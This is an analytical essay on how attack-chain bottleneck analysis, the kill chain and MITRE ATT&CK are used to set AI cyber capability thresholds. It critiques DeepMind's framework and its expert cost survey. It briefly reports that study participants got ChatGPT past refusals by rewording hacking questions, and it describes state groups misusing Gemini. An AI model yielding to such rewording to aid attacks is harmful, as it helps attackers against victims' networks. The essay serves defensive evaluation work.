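# Attack-chain bottleneck analysis and the design of AI cyber capability thresholds

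## What bottleneck analysis is and what it is for

Bottleneck analysis is a way to estimate how much an AI model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. An analyst divides a typical attack into stages, identifies which stages require the most time, money or skill, and tests whether the model makes those stages faster, cheaper or easier. The best-known version comes from Google DeepMind. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adapts two tools that network defenders already used: a seven-stage model of an attack and a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

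AI developers have since used the idea to set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must assess a model further or add safeguards. The industry's own guidance on the subject is the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and identifying them is the first core component listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Developers can use bottleneck analysis to set a threshold at the point where a model starts to remove the obstacles that now keep serious attacks rare. It is hard to determine whether gains measured at single stages can support one threshold for whole attacks.

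### The seven stages

An attack chain, or kill chain, is the ordered series of stages an attacker must complete, from studying the target to achieving the aim. The term comes from US military targeting doctrine. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, adapted it to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They had in mind well-funded groups that try repeatedly over years.

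The 2013 theft from the American retailer Target went through all seven stages of the kill chain. Thieves took about 40 million payment card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. Congressional staff later mapped the theft onto the chain in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They worked from press reports and outside experts' analyses, so several steps are best guesses.

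1. *Reconnaissance* is researching and choosing a target. Simple internet searches would have turned up Target's pages for suppliers, and files there gave away something about its internal network.
2. *Weaponization* is combining an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) with a remote-access tool in something the attacker can send. Here it was probably a PDF or Office document.
3. *Delivery* is getting that package to the victim. The thieves emailed it to a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that had a login for one of Target's outside systems. The malware may then have recorded the contractor's password.
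4. *Exploitation* is the moment the intruder's code runs, whether through a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick. The Senate staff put the card-reading malware here, as it began recording swipes at Target's checkouts.
5. *Installation* is securing a lasting foothold. The thieves kept their access to the contractor for some time and worked their way from the edge of Target's network to its payment terminals. Nobody has explained publicly quite how.
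6. *Command and control* is keeping a channel open between the compromised machines and the attacker outside. At Target it lasted more than a month.
7. *Actions on objectives* is whatever the attacker came for. Over two weeks in December the thieves copied the data out to servers abroad, at least one of them in Russia.

The stages fit the attack only loosely. The Senate staff had to combine two break-ins, one at the contractor and one at Target, into a single sequence, and the movement through Target's network has no stage of its own. An analyst who wants to estimate each stage's share of an attack's cost will immediately face this problem.

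Hutchins and colleagues concluded from the ordering that a defender needs to break only one stage, because the attacker needs every stage to work. Their evidence was a set of three emails sent to Lockheed Martin staff in March 2009. The first two carried an exploit for a flaw that Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The third, sent on 23 March, carried a zero-day exploit, one for a flaw that neither the defenders nor Microsoft, the software's maker, knew about. It still failed, because the attackers had reused the same backdoor and had sent the email through the same internet address as the second attempt, and the defenders were by then watching for both.

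So these attackers improved greatly at what is often the most demanding stage and gained nothing. A model that writes excellent exploits might help just as little if the attacker still gets caught at another stage. But this is one case, from a company with an unusually good security team. At Target, the security software raised alarms when the thieves installed the malware that moved the stolen data, and again when they updated it, but the staff did not act. Against a victim like that, help with a single stage could be enough for an attack to succeed.

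### How ATT&CK adds detail

Seven stages are too coarse for testing a model. "Delivery" covers an email attachment, a malicious website and a USB stick left in a car park, and a model might be good at helping with one and useless at the others. The usual remedy is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour kept by the American not-for-profit research organisation MITRE.

ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". Getting a first foothold in a network is a tactic. Phishing (tricking someone with a deceptive message) is one technique for it, and logging in with a real employee's or contractor's account is another. The Target thieves seem to have used both in turn. ATT&CK divides many techniques into sub-techniques, with separate entries for phishing by attachment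 and phishing by link.

The catalogue has grown a lot since its first public release in May 2015, which had 96 techniques under 9 tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The version of 13 October 2026 has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). It also adds techniques that involve AI and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

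ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some of them, because attackers change their immediate goals as they go. The kill chain puts the stages of an attack in order but gives little other detail. An evaluator therefore wants both the kill chain, to show where in an attack a difficulty falls, and ATT&CK, to show what a model would have to do there.

Neither records how common an action is or what resources it takes. ATT&CK draws mainly on public reports, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. They also warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist. A set of tests could cover a hundred techniques and still miss the two or three that slow attackers down.

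### Uplift, and what a test score leaves out

Uplift is the improvement an attacker gets from an AI model compared with the tools available without it. It therefore depends heavily on what attackers can already get. Criminals could buy the checkout malware used in the Target theft, before it was tailored, for $1,800 to $2,300 on underground forums. A model that could write the same program from scratch would look alarming in a demonstration, but it would save such a buyer only about $2,000.

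Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift. Capability uplift makes people more skilled, so that more of them can mount sophisticated attacks, as when a gang that could never have found a zero-day now can. Throughput uplift lets attackers work faster and at greater scale, as when a fraud gang that already writes convincing emails starts writing ten thousand a day in twelve languages. They also list a third risk, new threats from systems that act on their own, which overlaps with both. The two kinds of uplift call for different thresholds because capability uplift adds new attackers, while throughput uplift lets existing attackers do more, and the volume can overwhelm defenders even if no attacker has become more skilled.

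In early 2025, the DeepMind team judged that the models of the time mostly offered speed and scale. That judgment was based on models that are weak by today's standards, mainly Gemini 2.0 Flash. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models began completing expert-level cyber tasks during 2025, which usually require ten or more years of experience. In 2023, models were completing apprentice-level tasks.

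Evaluators produce results like these in several ways. The most common is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string of text. In DeepMind's runs, the model got a goal, a description of the environment, a tool for typing commands, and 30 turns to find the string. A more ambitious test uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Evaluators also use plain question-and-answer tests of security knowledge.

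If a model solves 60% of a set of CTFs, that score doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker. It doesn't show what the attacker could already do without the model, or at what price. It may overstate the model's usefulness, because the puzzles usually involve one small target, while a company has thousands of machines and people watching them. It may also understate it, because a human attacker can supply the one step at which the model got stuck. The puzzles also cover some stages of an attack much more than others. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing evaluations focused heavily on exploiting flaws and much less on reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access once inside, all areas where they thought AI had significant potential.

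Their main complaint, a more practical one, was that a company cannot tell from a high score on reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) whether to buy different software, retrain its staff or do nothing. Defenders need to know which part of which attack is about to get cheaper for attackers.

### The cost collapse argument

Hutchins and colleagues left attackers' costs and benefits for later research, and the DeepMind paper focuses on the costs. Its "cost collapse" argument is that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is that it drastically reduces the scarce time, money or expertise that some stages of an attack used to take.

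Bottleneck analysis starts from the observation that sophisticated attacks are uncommon because only well-resourced groups can pay for the expert time they require. Finding an unknown flaw can take an expert months. Turning the flaw into a reliable exploit takes more expert time, and so does preparing a well-researched deception aimed at one person. If a model does much of this work, people who could never have afforded such an attack can consider one.

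The same improvement is therefore worth very different amounts at different stages. If a stage accounts for a share *s* of an attack's total cost, and a model cuts the cost of that stage by a fraction *r*, the cost of the whole attack falls by a fraction *s* × *r*, provided the other stages don't change. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $50,000 goes to weaponization and $3,000 to installation. A model that halves the cost of weaponization saves the attacker 25% of the total, while one that eliminates the cost of installation saves only 3%. This is why the method starts with finding bottlenecks, and why DeepMind's survey of security experts used the word only for stages that take at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources.

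The sum works less well for capability uplift. If an attacker cannot do a stage at all and cannot hire anyone who can, a percentage saving poorly describes the effect of a model that makes the stage possible. Cheaper attacks also don't automatically mean more attacks, because criminals weigh the risk of arrest and the difficulty of turning stolen data into money, and a model may change neither. Rodriguez and colleagues want to know when a model will meaningfully affect the costs of attacks "and potentially incidence". A threshold meant to prevent harm depends heavily on whether lower costs do lead to more attacks.

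Statisticians measure inflation by pricing a fixed basket of household goods every month. The DeepMind team proposes tracking the costs of attacks in a similar way, using a basket of typical attacks that they would reprice as models improve and update as attackers change their habits.

### Four steps, written for defenders

The framework puts this into practice in four steps.

1. Choose a basket of typical attacks, or archetypes, from records of real incidents and of real attempts to misuse AI.
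2. Find the bottlenecks in each one, using incident data and experts' estimates of what each stage costs.
3. Test models on those bottlenecks, measuring how far they reduce the time, skill and effort involved compared with people working without AI.
4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score", where a higher score means the model could do more to upset the economics of attacking.

The DeepMind team wrote mainly for people who protect networks. The paper's stated aims are to find gaps in how evaluators test AI threats, to help defenders decide what to fix first, and to help security teams rehearse against AI-assisted attackers. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, describe the work to a general audience in the same way, as a means for security experts to identify and prioritise defences. The paper mentions Google's Frontier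 Safety Framework as the policy under which the company develops safeguards once it has mapped a model's abilities, but it gives no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

Google DeepMind's later safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the company's cyber risk modelling as a study of how far a model could reduce the cost of high-impact attacks, and cites the 2025 paper for the method. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to map misuse scenarios and look for bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful uplift.

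It is reasonable to use bottleneck analysis to set a capability threshold, but this requires more than the method's original purpose did. A defender with a limited budget needs to know which stage of an attack is getting cheaper fastest in order to decide where to spend next. That ranking can be right even if every cost estimate behind it is too low by half. A threshold is a specific amount of cost reduction beyond which the developer must act, so an error of that size would put it in the wrong place. Anyone who sets a threshold this way has to defend the size of the estimates as well as their order, and has to explain why that much saving, at those stages, means serious harm.

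## Choosing the attacks and dividing them into stages

There are too many kinds of cyberattack to analyze them all, so an analyst first picks a few representative ones, then decides where the stages of each begin and end. The analyst makes these choices before any testing, and they can determine the results.

### The seven archetypes

Rodriguez and colleagues drew DeepMind's set of attacks from three sources: a Google record of over 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks; a list of major incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank; and the files of Mandiant, Google's breach-response business. They chose seven, favouring attacks that are common in real incidents (prevalence), that do a lot of damage in money, disruption, reputation or stolen data (severity), and that AI could make much easier or faster (likelihood of benefiting from AI).

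| Archetype | What the attacker does | Some of DeepMind's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks someone with a deceptive message | Democratic National Committee email leak (2016), LoanDepot ransomware attack (2024) |
| Malware | Gets harmful software running on the victim's machines | WannaCry and NotPetya (2017) |
| Denial of service | Floods a service with traffic until it fails | Dyn (2016), GitHub (2018) |
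| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly reads or alters messages between two parties | Superfish adware (2015), KRACK Wi-Fi flaw (2017) |
| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input fields | Heartland Payment Systems (2008), TalkTalk (2015) |
| Zero-day attack | Uses a flaw unknown to those who could fix it | Stuxnet (2010), Sony Pictures (2014) |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants a script in a web page, which then runs in visitors' browsers | Roundcube webmail and Netgear (2024) |

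The team don't explain how they weighed the criteria against each other. Phishing would qualify on prevalence alone. The zero-day attack was presumably chosen for its severity, since very few groups have ever mounted anything like Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The paper's first lists of bottlenecks and its chart of possible cost reductions drop cross-site scripting and cover only the other six attacks, and the team don't say why.

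### What the 12,000 records are

The DeepMind team describe their 12,000 records in the abstract as instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents, and in the body of the paper as attempts to use AI. The second description fits the source better, so 12,000 is not a count of attacks. The records come from the research behind Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), for which Google's analysts studied what government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had typed into the Gemini web app. Many of the requests would look innocent from anyone else. Chinese groups, for instance, asked the kind of questions an IT administrator asks to save time. DeepMind's table of observed misuse also includes brainstorming a PR campaign, which the team put under weaponization.

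The record is therefore a good guide to what some state groups wanted from one chatbot in its early years, but it has large gaps as a sample of attackers. It leaves out ordinary criminals, groups that Google had not already identified, and people who used a rival's model or one they could run themselves. Gemini also refused the more elaborate and openly malicious requests, which are the ones a threshold is mostly about. One group asked for code for a denial-of-service tool and abandoned the session when Gemini refused, and nobody knows whether it got the code somewhere else.

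The totals also reflect what the busiest users do. Iranian groups used Gemini most, and more than 30% of their use came from one group, APT42, which concentrates on phishing. On these counts alone, phishing would rank high partly because APT42 used Gemini so much. The incident databases help correct for this.

The record has also dated quickly. In January 2025, the Google analysts found that AI made attackers more productive but gave them no new abilities. By that November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had reported on criminals as well as states, and on attackers who had deployed malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift to "industrial-scale" use. Google has also, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. An analyst choosing a basket today would have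 much better evidence about where AI helps, and might well choose differently.

### Problems with the list

The archetypes are different kinds of things. A denial-of-service attack can be a complete attack, while SQL injection is one way into a website's database. "Zero-day" describes who knows about a software flaw, which an attacker can use for almost any purpose. KRACK, one of the man-in-the-middle examples, is a Wi-Fi attack method that researchers published in 2017, not an actual incident.

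The categories therefore overlap. DeepMind files the LoanDepot ransomware attack under phishing, although the paper counts ransomware as malware. Stuxnet was malware that used zero-days, and the Target theft would fit phishing and malware equally well. This overlap matters little to a defender deciding what to worry about, but it can make a score count the same improvement more than once. A model that wrote better phishing emails would raise the scores for phishing, malware and any other category where the attack starts with an email.

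The list also lacks an archetype for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a product before it reaches its customers. These attacks appear only as one way of spreading malware.

An analyst can avoid most of the overlap by starting from the harm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends beginning with the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, then writing scenarios that name the attacker, the flaws, the techniques, the stages and the likely damage. DeepMind's team did something similar. It asked experts to estimate the costs of thirteen historical attacks, which it grouped into infrastructure attacks, destructive attacks, espionage and data breaches. Starting from the harm seems better for setting a threshold, because the threshold is about severe harm, and phishing or SQL injection can then be treated as a stage of a larger attack. However,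 each scenario is narrower, so the analyst needs more of them.

Choosing attacks because AI could help with them makes the analysis partly circular, since it's then no surprise to find that AI could help. The team also say they looked for stages "historically bottlenecked by human ingenuity, time, or specialized skills", so they did part of the second step, finding the bottlenecks, during the first.

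This choice is defensible, because testing is expensive and attacks that no model will affect would waste the budget. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies a similar filter, keeping only scenarios where AI should noticeably raise the odds of success, the number of attacks or the strength of the defences an attacker can take on. But a 30% fall in the cost of this basket would not mean a 30% fall in the cost of cyberattacks generally, since the team picked the basket for its sensitivity to AI. The filter can also hide AI's effects. An attack that looked safe from AI in early 2025 would never enter the basket, so the tests would not detect models becoming good at it. Every round of testing could include a few attacks that the analyst expects AI not to affect, which would guard against both errors at modest cost.

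### Which attacker, and which target

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines a scenario by its actor, its target and its type of attack, or vector. Phishing, for example, is a vector, and the term doesn't specify who attacks or who is attacked. The paper suggests the DeepMind paper as a starting point for the vectors. The analyst then combines actors, targets and vectors and keeps the combinations that matter most.

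The answer depends heavily on the actor, as an early example shows. Before DeepMind's paper, Hamin and Scott (2024), in *Hacking with AI*, a report for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, merged the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK into five phases. For each phase, they considered whether AI at the time made skilled attackers better, and whether it brought in less skilled attackers or let them do more. They split one phase, gaining access, in two.

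| Phase | Does AI improve skilled attackers? | Does AI add unskilled attackers or let them do more? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Maybe | Yes |
| Gaining access by deceiving people | Yes | Yes |
| Gaining access by finding software flaws | No, though likely to change | No |
| Gaining privileges and moving between systems | No | Maybe, if the output is reliable |
| Impact (for example, encrypting or stealing files) | No | Maybe, if the output is reliable |
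| Evading defences | No, though likely to change | No |

Hamin and Scott drew mostly on published research, plus a small experiment of their own. Over a week in June 2023, four people, three of whom had never written code, played online hacking games with either ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) or Google Search. ChatGPT helped them get working code and commands sooner, but it also made things up, which beginners would struggle to notice. It refused general questions about breaking into websites, though several players got around this by rewording them. Four people are too few to support much of a conclusion, and the entries for skilled attackers are now out of date. Google's zero-day case suggests that the "no" for finding flaws is now wrong. Hamin and Scott expected that, and marked it as an area of high risk.

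The division into stages has held up better than the entries for each stage. If they had kept "gaining access" as one stage, a single answer would have had to cover both deceiving people, where AI helped, and finding flaws, where it didn't. Their narrower category for deceiving people still combines methods that AI helped with to different degrees. Two studies they cite found that emails written by a language model got fewer clicks than emails written by people with some expertise, so skilled phishers had little to gain from AI-written emails. Their "yes" for skilled attackers is based on faked voices and video. Reconnaissance also combines tasks that AI affected differently. A model could speed up searches of public information, but attackers probed networks with scanning tools that anyone could already get.

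CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues instead that mid-tier attackers gain most. This is plausible because a competent criminal gang can spot a model's mistakes, which a novice can't, but still lacks much of what a state's hackers have. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most developers' thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers and rarely deal with state-backed groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. DeepMind's evidence of misuse fits these thresholds poorly because it comes from state-backed groups, and novices may get stuck at quite different stages.

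The target's defences can also change which step is the bottleneck. Against a company that hasn't updated its software in a year, an attacker can use a published exploit, so finding a flaw takes almost no effort. If the company installs every update promptly, the same attacker may need a zero-day, and finding one can take more effort than any other part of the attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* treats the level of defence as determined by the choice of target, and includes two pairs of scenarios to explore whether AI lets attackers move up to larger, better-defended victims. This is sensible because AI assistance may be decisive against a well-defended target even if it makes little difference against an easy one.

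Several companies' thresholds mention "hardened" or well-protected targets for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that there is limited agreement on what counts as good protection, so two companies could use the same word and test against quite different networks.

### Objections to attack chains

Security people have argued about the kill chain for years. Some of their complaints matter only to defenders. One is that the first stages take place outside the victim's network, where the victim can't see them, but an evaluator can estimate an attack's cost without seeing it happen. Other complaints are central to a cost analysis.

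Attackers skip stages, as Microsoft points out, and they also repeat them. An intruder may look around, steal a login and move to another machine twenty times in one attack. The chain lists each stage only once, so the analyst has to count the effort of all twenty rounds. Otherwise, a step that takes little effort each time but a lot in total will look unimportant.

Skipping causes a worse problem, because an attacker who can skip stages has a choice of routes. Suppose one way into a company costs $100,000, most of it for a zero-day, and another costs $2,000 for an employee's stolen password. If an AI model cuts the cost of the first route to $10,000, the attacker will still buy the password. But if the company also requires a code from the employee's phone, and the password is useless without it, the attacker's cheapest way in has fallen from $100,000 to $10,000. An analyst can't distinguish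 these cases by estimating the cost of a single chain, and has to estimate the cost of the alternatives too, for a stated target.

The usual reply to the complaint about order is to use ATT&CK, whose tactics MITRE leaves unordered. This works for adding up costs, since the total is the same in any order. It works less well for judging whether an attack succeeds, because some actions depend on others. For example, an attacker can't copy files off a server they haven't reached. An evaluator who drops the order has to add those dependencies back manually.

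Another long-standing complaint is that the chain gives little detail about the period when an intruder becomes active inside a network. Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, a 2014 critique, placed this gap between the command-and-control and actions-on-objectives stages, a "vast place" where targeted attackers thrive unseen. Its larger criticism was that the chain encourages defenders to concentrate on keeping malware out, when a determined attacker will get in anyway. The Target theft also involved work that falls in this gap, and different analysts will assign such work to different stages in a cost analysis.

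Paul Pols, a Dutch security researcher, introduced the Unified Kill Chain in 2017. It merges the kill chain with ATT&CK into 18 ordered phases. Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain*, which applies it to ransomware, groups the phases into three stages: initial foothold, network propagation and action on objectives. Giving movement inside the network its own stage is an improvement, though an ordered list of 18 phases still can't show every detour an attacker might take.

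The hardest objection to answer is that ATT&CK records what attackers have already done, so a basket built from it can miss an attack that only AI makes practical. MITRE includes some published research on new techniques, but only where it resembles what attackers commonly do. A partial remedy, from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, is to look deliberately for scenarios that were impossible before language models, but no incident data exists for those, so their costs would be guesses. ATT&CK remains useful as a shared vocabulary once such attacks occur. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used it at Anthropic to sort real cases of AI misuse.

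### One ransomware attack, divided two ways

Whether an analysis finds a bottleneck can depend on how finely it divides the attack into stages. In the invented figures below, a ransomware gang spends 100 working days on one company. It breaks in, spreads through the network, copies out data to use as blackmail and encrypts the company's systems. The first column follows the three main stages of the Unified Kill Chain, and the last divides the same work more finely, roughly following ATT&CK's tactics.

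| Coarse stage | Days | The same work, divided finely |
|---|---|---|
| Initial foothold | 31 | Research 7, preparing tools and servers 16, getting in 4, keeping access 4 |
| Network propagation | 44 | Exploring the network 8, gaining privileges 9, stealing logins 9, moving between machines 9, avoiding detection 9 |
| Action on objectives | 25 | Gathering data 7, copying it out 6, encrypting systems 12 |

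By the 10% rule from DeepMind's survey, all three coarse stages are bottlenecks, and network propagation is the largest. With a finer division, only preparing tools (16%) and encrypting systems (12%) are bottlenecks. No step within network propagation qualifies, although the gang still spends 44 of its 100 days on that stage.

An evaluator who tests only bottlenecks would now test tasks that make up 28% of the attack and ignore the tasks inside the network, which make up 44%. If a model halved the time spent on those ignored tasks, the gang would save 22 days, and the evaluator would miss the entire saving. That is 8 days more than the gang would save if the model halved the time spent on both remaining bottlenecks.

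The coarse division correctly marks the initial foothold as expensive, but it doesn't show that more than half of that cost is preparation. A test of whether the model can write a convincing phishing email would therefore seem to test the bottleneck but would cover only a small part of it.

With Lockheed Martin's seven stages, the result depends on which stage the analyst assigns the 44 days to. Installation accounts for 48% of the total if it includes them, while actions on objectives accounts for 69% if they are counted there instead.

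Whether a stage counts as a bottleneck depends partly on how many stages there are. If an attack has *n* stages, the most expensive one must account for at least 1/*n* of the total cost. With seven stages that is about 14%, so at least one stage will always count as a bottleneck under a 10% rule, however evenly the attacker's effort is spread. With eleven or more, there may be none. The boundaries between stages can also change. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. An attack that had 12% of its cost in Defense Evasion could now have 6% in each, and neither would count as a bottleneck, even though the attack itself hasn't changed.

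Splitting a stage doesn't change the estimated saving for the whole attack, as long as evaluators measure every piece, because that saving is the sum of each stage's share multiplied by the cut in its cost. The problem comes from using a fixed cut-off to decide what to measure. Evaluators could instead start with the most expensive tasks and keep going until the tests cover most of the total cost, say 80%.

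A reasonable rule is to split a stage when a model would help with one part and not the other, as Hamin and Scott did with gaining access, and to keep tasks together when the same ability would make all of them easier. If one skill covers all five tasks inside the gang's network, they belong in one stage and the bottleneck comes back. Nobody knows for certain which tasks go together until they have tested a model, so the first division is partly a guess and the analyst should expect to revise it.

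## Finding the stages that limit attackers

Once the attacks are chosen and divided into stages, the analyst has to estimate what each stage costs the attacker, since attackers don't publish their costs. Rodriguez and colleagues first listed likely bottlenecks from Mandiant's reconstructions of real breaches, then asked ten security experts to estimate the cost of every stage of thirteen famous attacks.

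"Bottleneck" means different things in the two rounds. In the body of the paper, it is a stage with significant hurdles for the attacker, who may lack time or knowledge or be unable to repeat the work at scale. In the survey, it is any stage that meets the 10% rule, measured in working days and money. The survey definition is much easier to measure, but it leaves out a lot of what makes a stage hard.

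### The list from incident files

The first list is sensible but not very selective. For phishing, it has three bottlenecks: researching the target, preparing the malicious file or link, and delivering it. These make up nearly all the work of a phishing attack before somebody clicks. For malware, it has five: writing the malware, avoiding detection, delivering it, keeping it on the machine and communicating with it. For zero-day exploits, the bottlenecks are finding the flaw, writing a reliable exploit, using it before a fix arrives, keeping the flaw secret and choosing targets valuable enough to justify using it.

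The list is of little use to an evaluator with a limited budget, because it includes almost everything and has no numbers. The survey meant to check the list only partly supported it. Keeping malware on a machine and communicating with it belong mostly to installation and command and control, the two stages that the experts gave the smallest shares of the cost.

The survey couldn't check every bottleneck on the list. The experts estimated the cost of thirteen complete historical campaigns, not of DeepMind's seven archetypes. None of those campaigns was mainly a denial-of-service attack, so the bottlenecks for that archetype still depend on the team's reading of the incident files.

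### How the survey worked

The team picked attacks that caused, or could have caused, catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or the loss of state secrets. They left out attacks before 2010 so that the victims' defences would be reasonably modern.

- *Infrastructure:* Stuxnet (2010) and the attack on Ukraine's power grid (2015).
- *Destruction and ransomware:* WannaCry and NotPetya (2017) and the attack on Ireland's health service (2021).
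- *Espionage:* Duqu 2.0 (2015), the US Office of Personnel Management (2015), SolarWinds (2020) and the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft (2023).
- *Data breaches:* Target (2013), Anthem (2015), Equifax (2017) and Marriott (2018).

All ten experts worked in offensive security at Google. Each reviewed two attacks, and seven attacks had two reviewers while six had one. For each stage of an attack, the expert read a detailed description of what the attacker did and achieved, then estimated what a Google security expert of median skill would need to do the same without AI tools. Fixing the skill level makes the estimates comparable, and excluding AI tools gives a baseline for measuring uplift.

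The experts gave ranges for the days of work and for direct expenses such as hardware. They rated their confidence in each estimate as low, medium or high. They also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker could spend on each stage, because the original attackers may have wasted effort.

Experts then reviewed the estimates. If two had estimated the cost of the same attack, each read the other's figures and reasoning and could revise their own. If only one had, a second expert commented anonymously.

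The team then converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year, worked out each stage's share of the total, and applied the 10% rule. They don't explain why they chose 10%.

### What the experts' figures show

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (out of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
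| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% (11.00% without SolarWinds) | $525,000 ($16,500 without SolarWinds) |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

It isn't clear which attacks these averages cover. In their summary, Rodriguez and colleagues refer to averages over the attacks in which a stage was a bottleneck. The shares can't be that, because a stage needs a share of at least 10% to count as a bottleneck and four of the seven average less. The shares also add up to 100.46%, about what you would expect if they cover all thirteen attacks. The dollar figures may cover all thirteen too, but the team don't say.

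Weaponization's 36% in the top row includes four attacks in which it took less than 10% of the cost. For the average over all thirteen attacks to be 36%, it must have averaged between 47% and 52% in the other nine. So where weaponization was a bottleneck, it made up about half the cost of the attack on average.

The 13 attacks have 34 bottlenecks in total, or about 2.6 each. An evaluator can therefore cover most of the cost of a typical attack by testing two or three of its seven stages. This works less well for the four data breaches, where the experts found the bottlenecks more evenly spread.

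The dollar figures are easier to picture as time. A $500,000 salary spread over 250 working days a year is $2,000 a day, so the average weaponization stage takes about 103 expert-days, or roughly five months' work for one person. Reconnaissance takes 22 days and installation about four. If a year has 220 working days instead, weaponization takes 91 days.

In the SolarWinds attack, spies tampered with a software company's product and used it to reach the company's customers. Including this attack raises the average cost of the last stage, actions on objectives, from $16,500 to $525,000. If both averages cover all the attacks, the last stage of SolarWinds cost about $6.6 million, or 13 years of an expert's time, which was about 97% of the attack's total cost. In that case, weaponization was far from being a bottleneck in the most expensive of the thirteen attacks.

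The team reasonably reported the average with and without such an extreme case. But SolarWinds may be unusual only because few groups can do that much work once they are inside. If so, a model could make such attacks more common, and an evaluator who excludes SolarWinds will give too little attention to the last stage.

### Reasons to doubt the sizes

The sample is small, with ten experts and thirteen attacks, and the published results don't show how much the experts disagreed. The team collected ranges, confidence ratings and, for seven attacks, two separate opinions, but published only averages and didn't explain how it turned the ranges into single figures. The conversion method matters most for stages near the bottleneck cut-off. If an expert thinks a stage would take between 5 and 15 days in an attack that otherwise takes 100, the stage's share of the total time could be anything from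 4.8% to 13%, and whether it counts as a bottleneck depends on which end of the range the analyst uses.

The survey uses a median Google expert as its reference point, who is far more skilled than most criminals and so completes technical stages much faster. A novice might need ten times as long for weaponization, or might never manage it. The survey therefore comes closest to describing a well-staffed state group, while most developers' thresholds focus on low-skilled attackers.

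The salary can also change which stages count as bottlenecks, because the experts estimated direct expenses as well as labour, and a higher salary makes those expenses a smaller share of the total. If the shares included only labour, the salary would multiply every stage equally and make no difference. Suppose a hypothetical gang spends 100 days writing malware and $20,000 on servers. At Google's $2,000 a day, the servers are 9% of the total and don't qualify. At $200 a day, which is a good wage in much of the world, they are half of the total.

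All thirteen attacks also succeeded, at least well enough to become famous. If most would-be attackers give up or get caught at a particular stage, a sample of successes is poor evidence of which stage it is, because it includes only groups that got through. A set of failed attacks would help but would be hard to assemble, because victims often never learn of them and attackers don't publicize them.

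The experts were also estimating what it would take to repeat a past attack. They knew the target, the route and that it had worked, while the original attackers had to find all that out and presumably abandoned other routes first. Dead ends are probably most common in reconnaissance and in the search for usable flaws, so the survey likely underestimates the difficulty of those two stages, its most common bottlenecks.

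Correcting that last error would put weaponization and reconnaissance further ahead, so it doesn't affect which stages rank highest. The order of the stages at the bottom of the table is much less certain. A threshold also depends on the amounts, and several of these problems suggest that the amounts are too low by an unknown factor.

### Cheap stages that stop attacks

A stage can take little effort and still be where most attacks fail. The survey could not record this because its experts estimated the effort for each stage assuming it would succeed.

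In *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (2018), a red team (specialists who play the attacker) estimated both the cost of getting through each of four layers of an attack and the chance of succeeding. Its estimates depended on which protections the defenders had in place. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) describes a model in which every step has a difficulty and a chance of detection, and a detected attacker can lose ground. Attackers in that model can end up spending most of their time trying to regain a foothold and rarely achieving their goal. A cost estimate for a single run through the stages without setbacks would miss nearly all of that effort.

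In a hypothetical attack, preparing the tools takes 95 days and always works. Getting them past the target's monitoring takes 5 days and works one time in four, and each failure exposes the tools, so the attacker has to start over. On average, the attacker needs four attempts, or 400 days. By the 10% rule, only preparation is a bottleneck. Yet a model that doubled the chance of getting past the monitoring would save the attacker 200 days, while one that halved the preparation time would save 190.

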